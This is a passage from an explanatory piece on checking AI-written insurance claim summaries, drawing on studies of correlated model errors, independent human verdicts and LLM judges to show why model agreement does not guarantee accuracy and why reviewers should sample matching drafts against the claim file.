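Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal activity. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method that rate rose slightly. Their formula shows why a lower correlation may not help much. Suppose the insurer replaces its second draft with one from a less similar model that is wrong 20% of the time, and ρ falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Both drafts would then be wrong for 6.8% of claims instead of 6.4%, and the reviewer would have more than twice as many claims where exactly one draft is wrong.

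Even very different models read the same claim file and follow the same instructions, so they may all get the claim wrong if the invoice scan is smudged or the prompt doesn't ask about exclusions. The insurer could reduce that risk by having one model work from the claim form and another from the plumber's invoice.

### Giving a verdict before the comparison

Reviewers who decide what is right before they see any AI output can't be swayed by the drafts' agreement. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a version of this with ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and fake videos. In their method, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

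The researchers simulated this procedure by combining verdicts that people had given without AI help. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Some of that gain may come from using a second person, which the procedure required in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The overall figure is misleading for an insurer trying to catch AI errors. The procedure was correct about 10 percentage points more often than people with AI advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less often when the AI was wrong. It therefore raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer AI errors. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

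The procedure did worse on the AI's errors because people working alone often made the same ones. The second person rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time. Among people who had reached a different, correct answer before seeing the AI's advice, 80% kept their answer. Keeping the judgements separate prevents people from copying the AI, but both can still get the same hard cases wrong.

A summary has no yes-or-no answer, so a claims reviewer would also need something to write down before seeing the drafts. A short list of the date, the repair bill and any possible exclusions would be enough. Making the list would take extra time, and it wouldn't catch every error. The teaching experts had scored each video themselves and still missed more than half of the planted errors.

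### Going back to the claim file

Checking drafts against the file can catch an error even when every draft contains it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that consensus doesn't make answers reliable, so reliability has to come from better models or from tying answers to sources.

A reviewer is more likely to notice an omission by starting with the file and checking whether each important fact appears in the summary. A reviewer who starts with the summary and looks up each statement will find the wrong repair bill but may never reach the plumber's note about the leak. The LLM judges that checked clinical notes also did somewhat better when they first listed the facts in the transcript.

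This check can fail too. If an LLM judge does it, the judge may misread the invoice the same way as the model that wrote the summary. Litvak cites earlier work, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given the original document. People can also overlook a note, and no reviewer can find a document that is missing from the file.

The larger obstacle is the reviewer's time. A reviewer who reads every file from beginning to end has little need for a second draft and loses the time saved by comparing drafts. A faster plan is to open the file for every conflict and for a random sample of claims on which the drafts match. If 4.3% of matching pairs are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about 13 errors. Reviewers who open the file only when drafts conflict will never see those errors, and their records will make the model look more reliable than it is.
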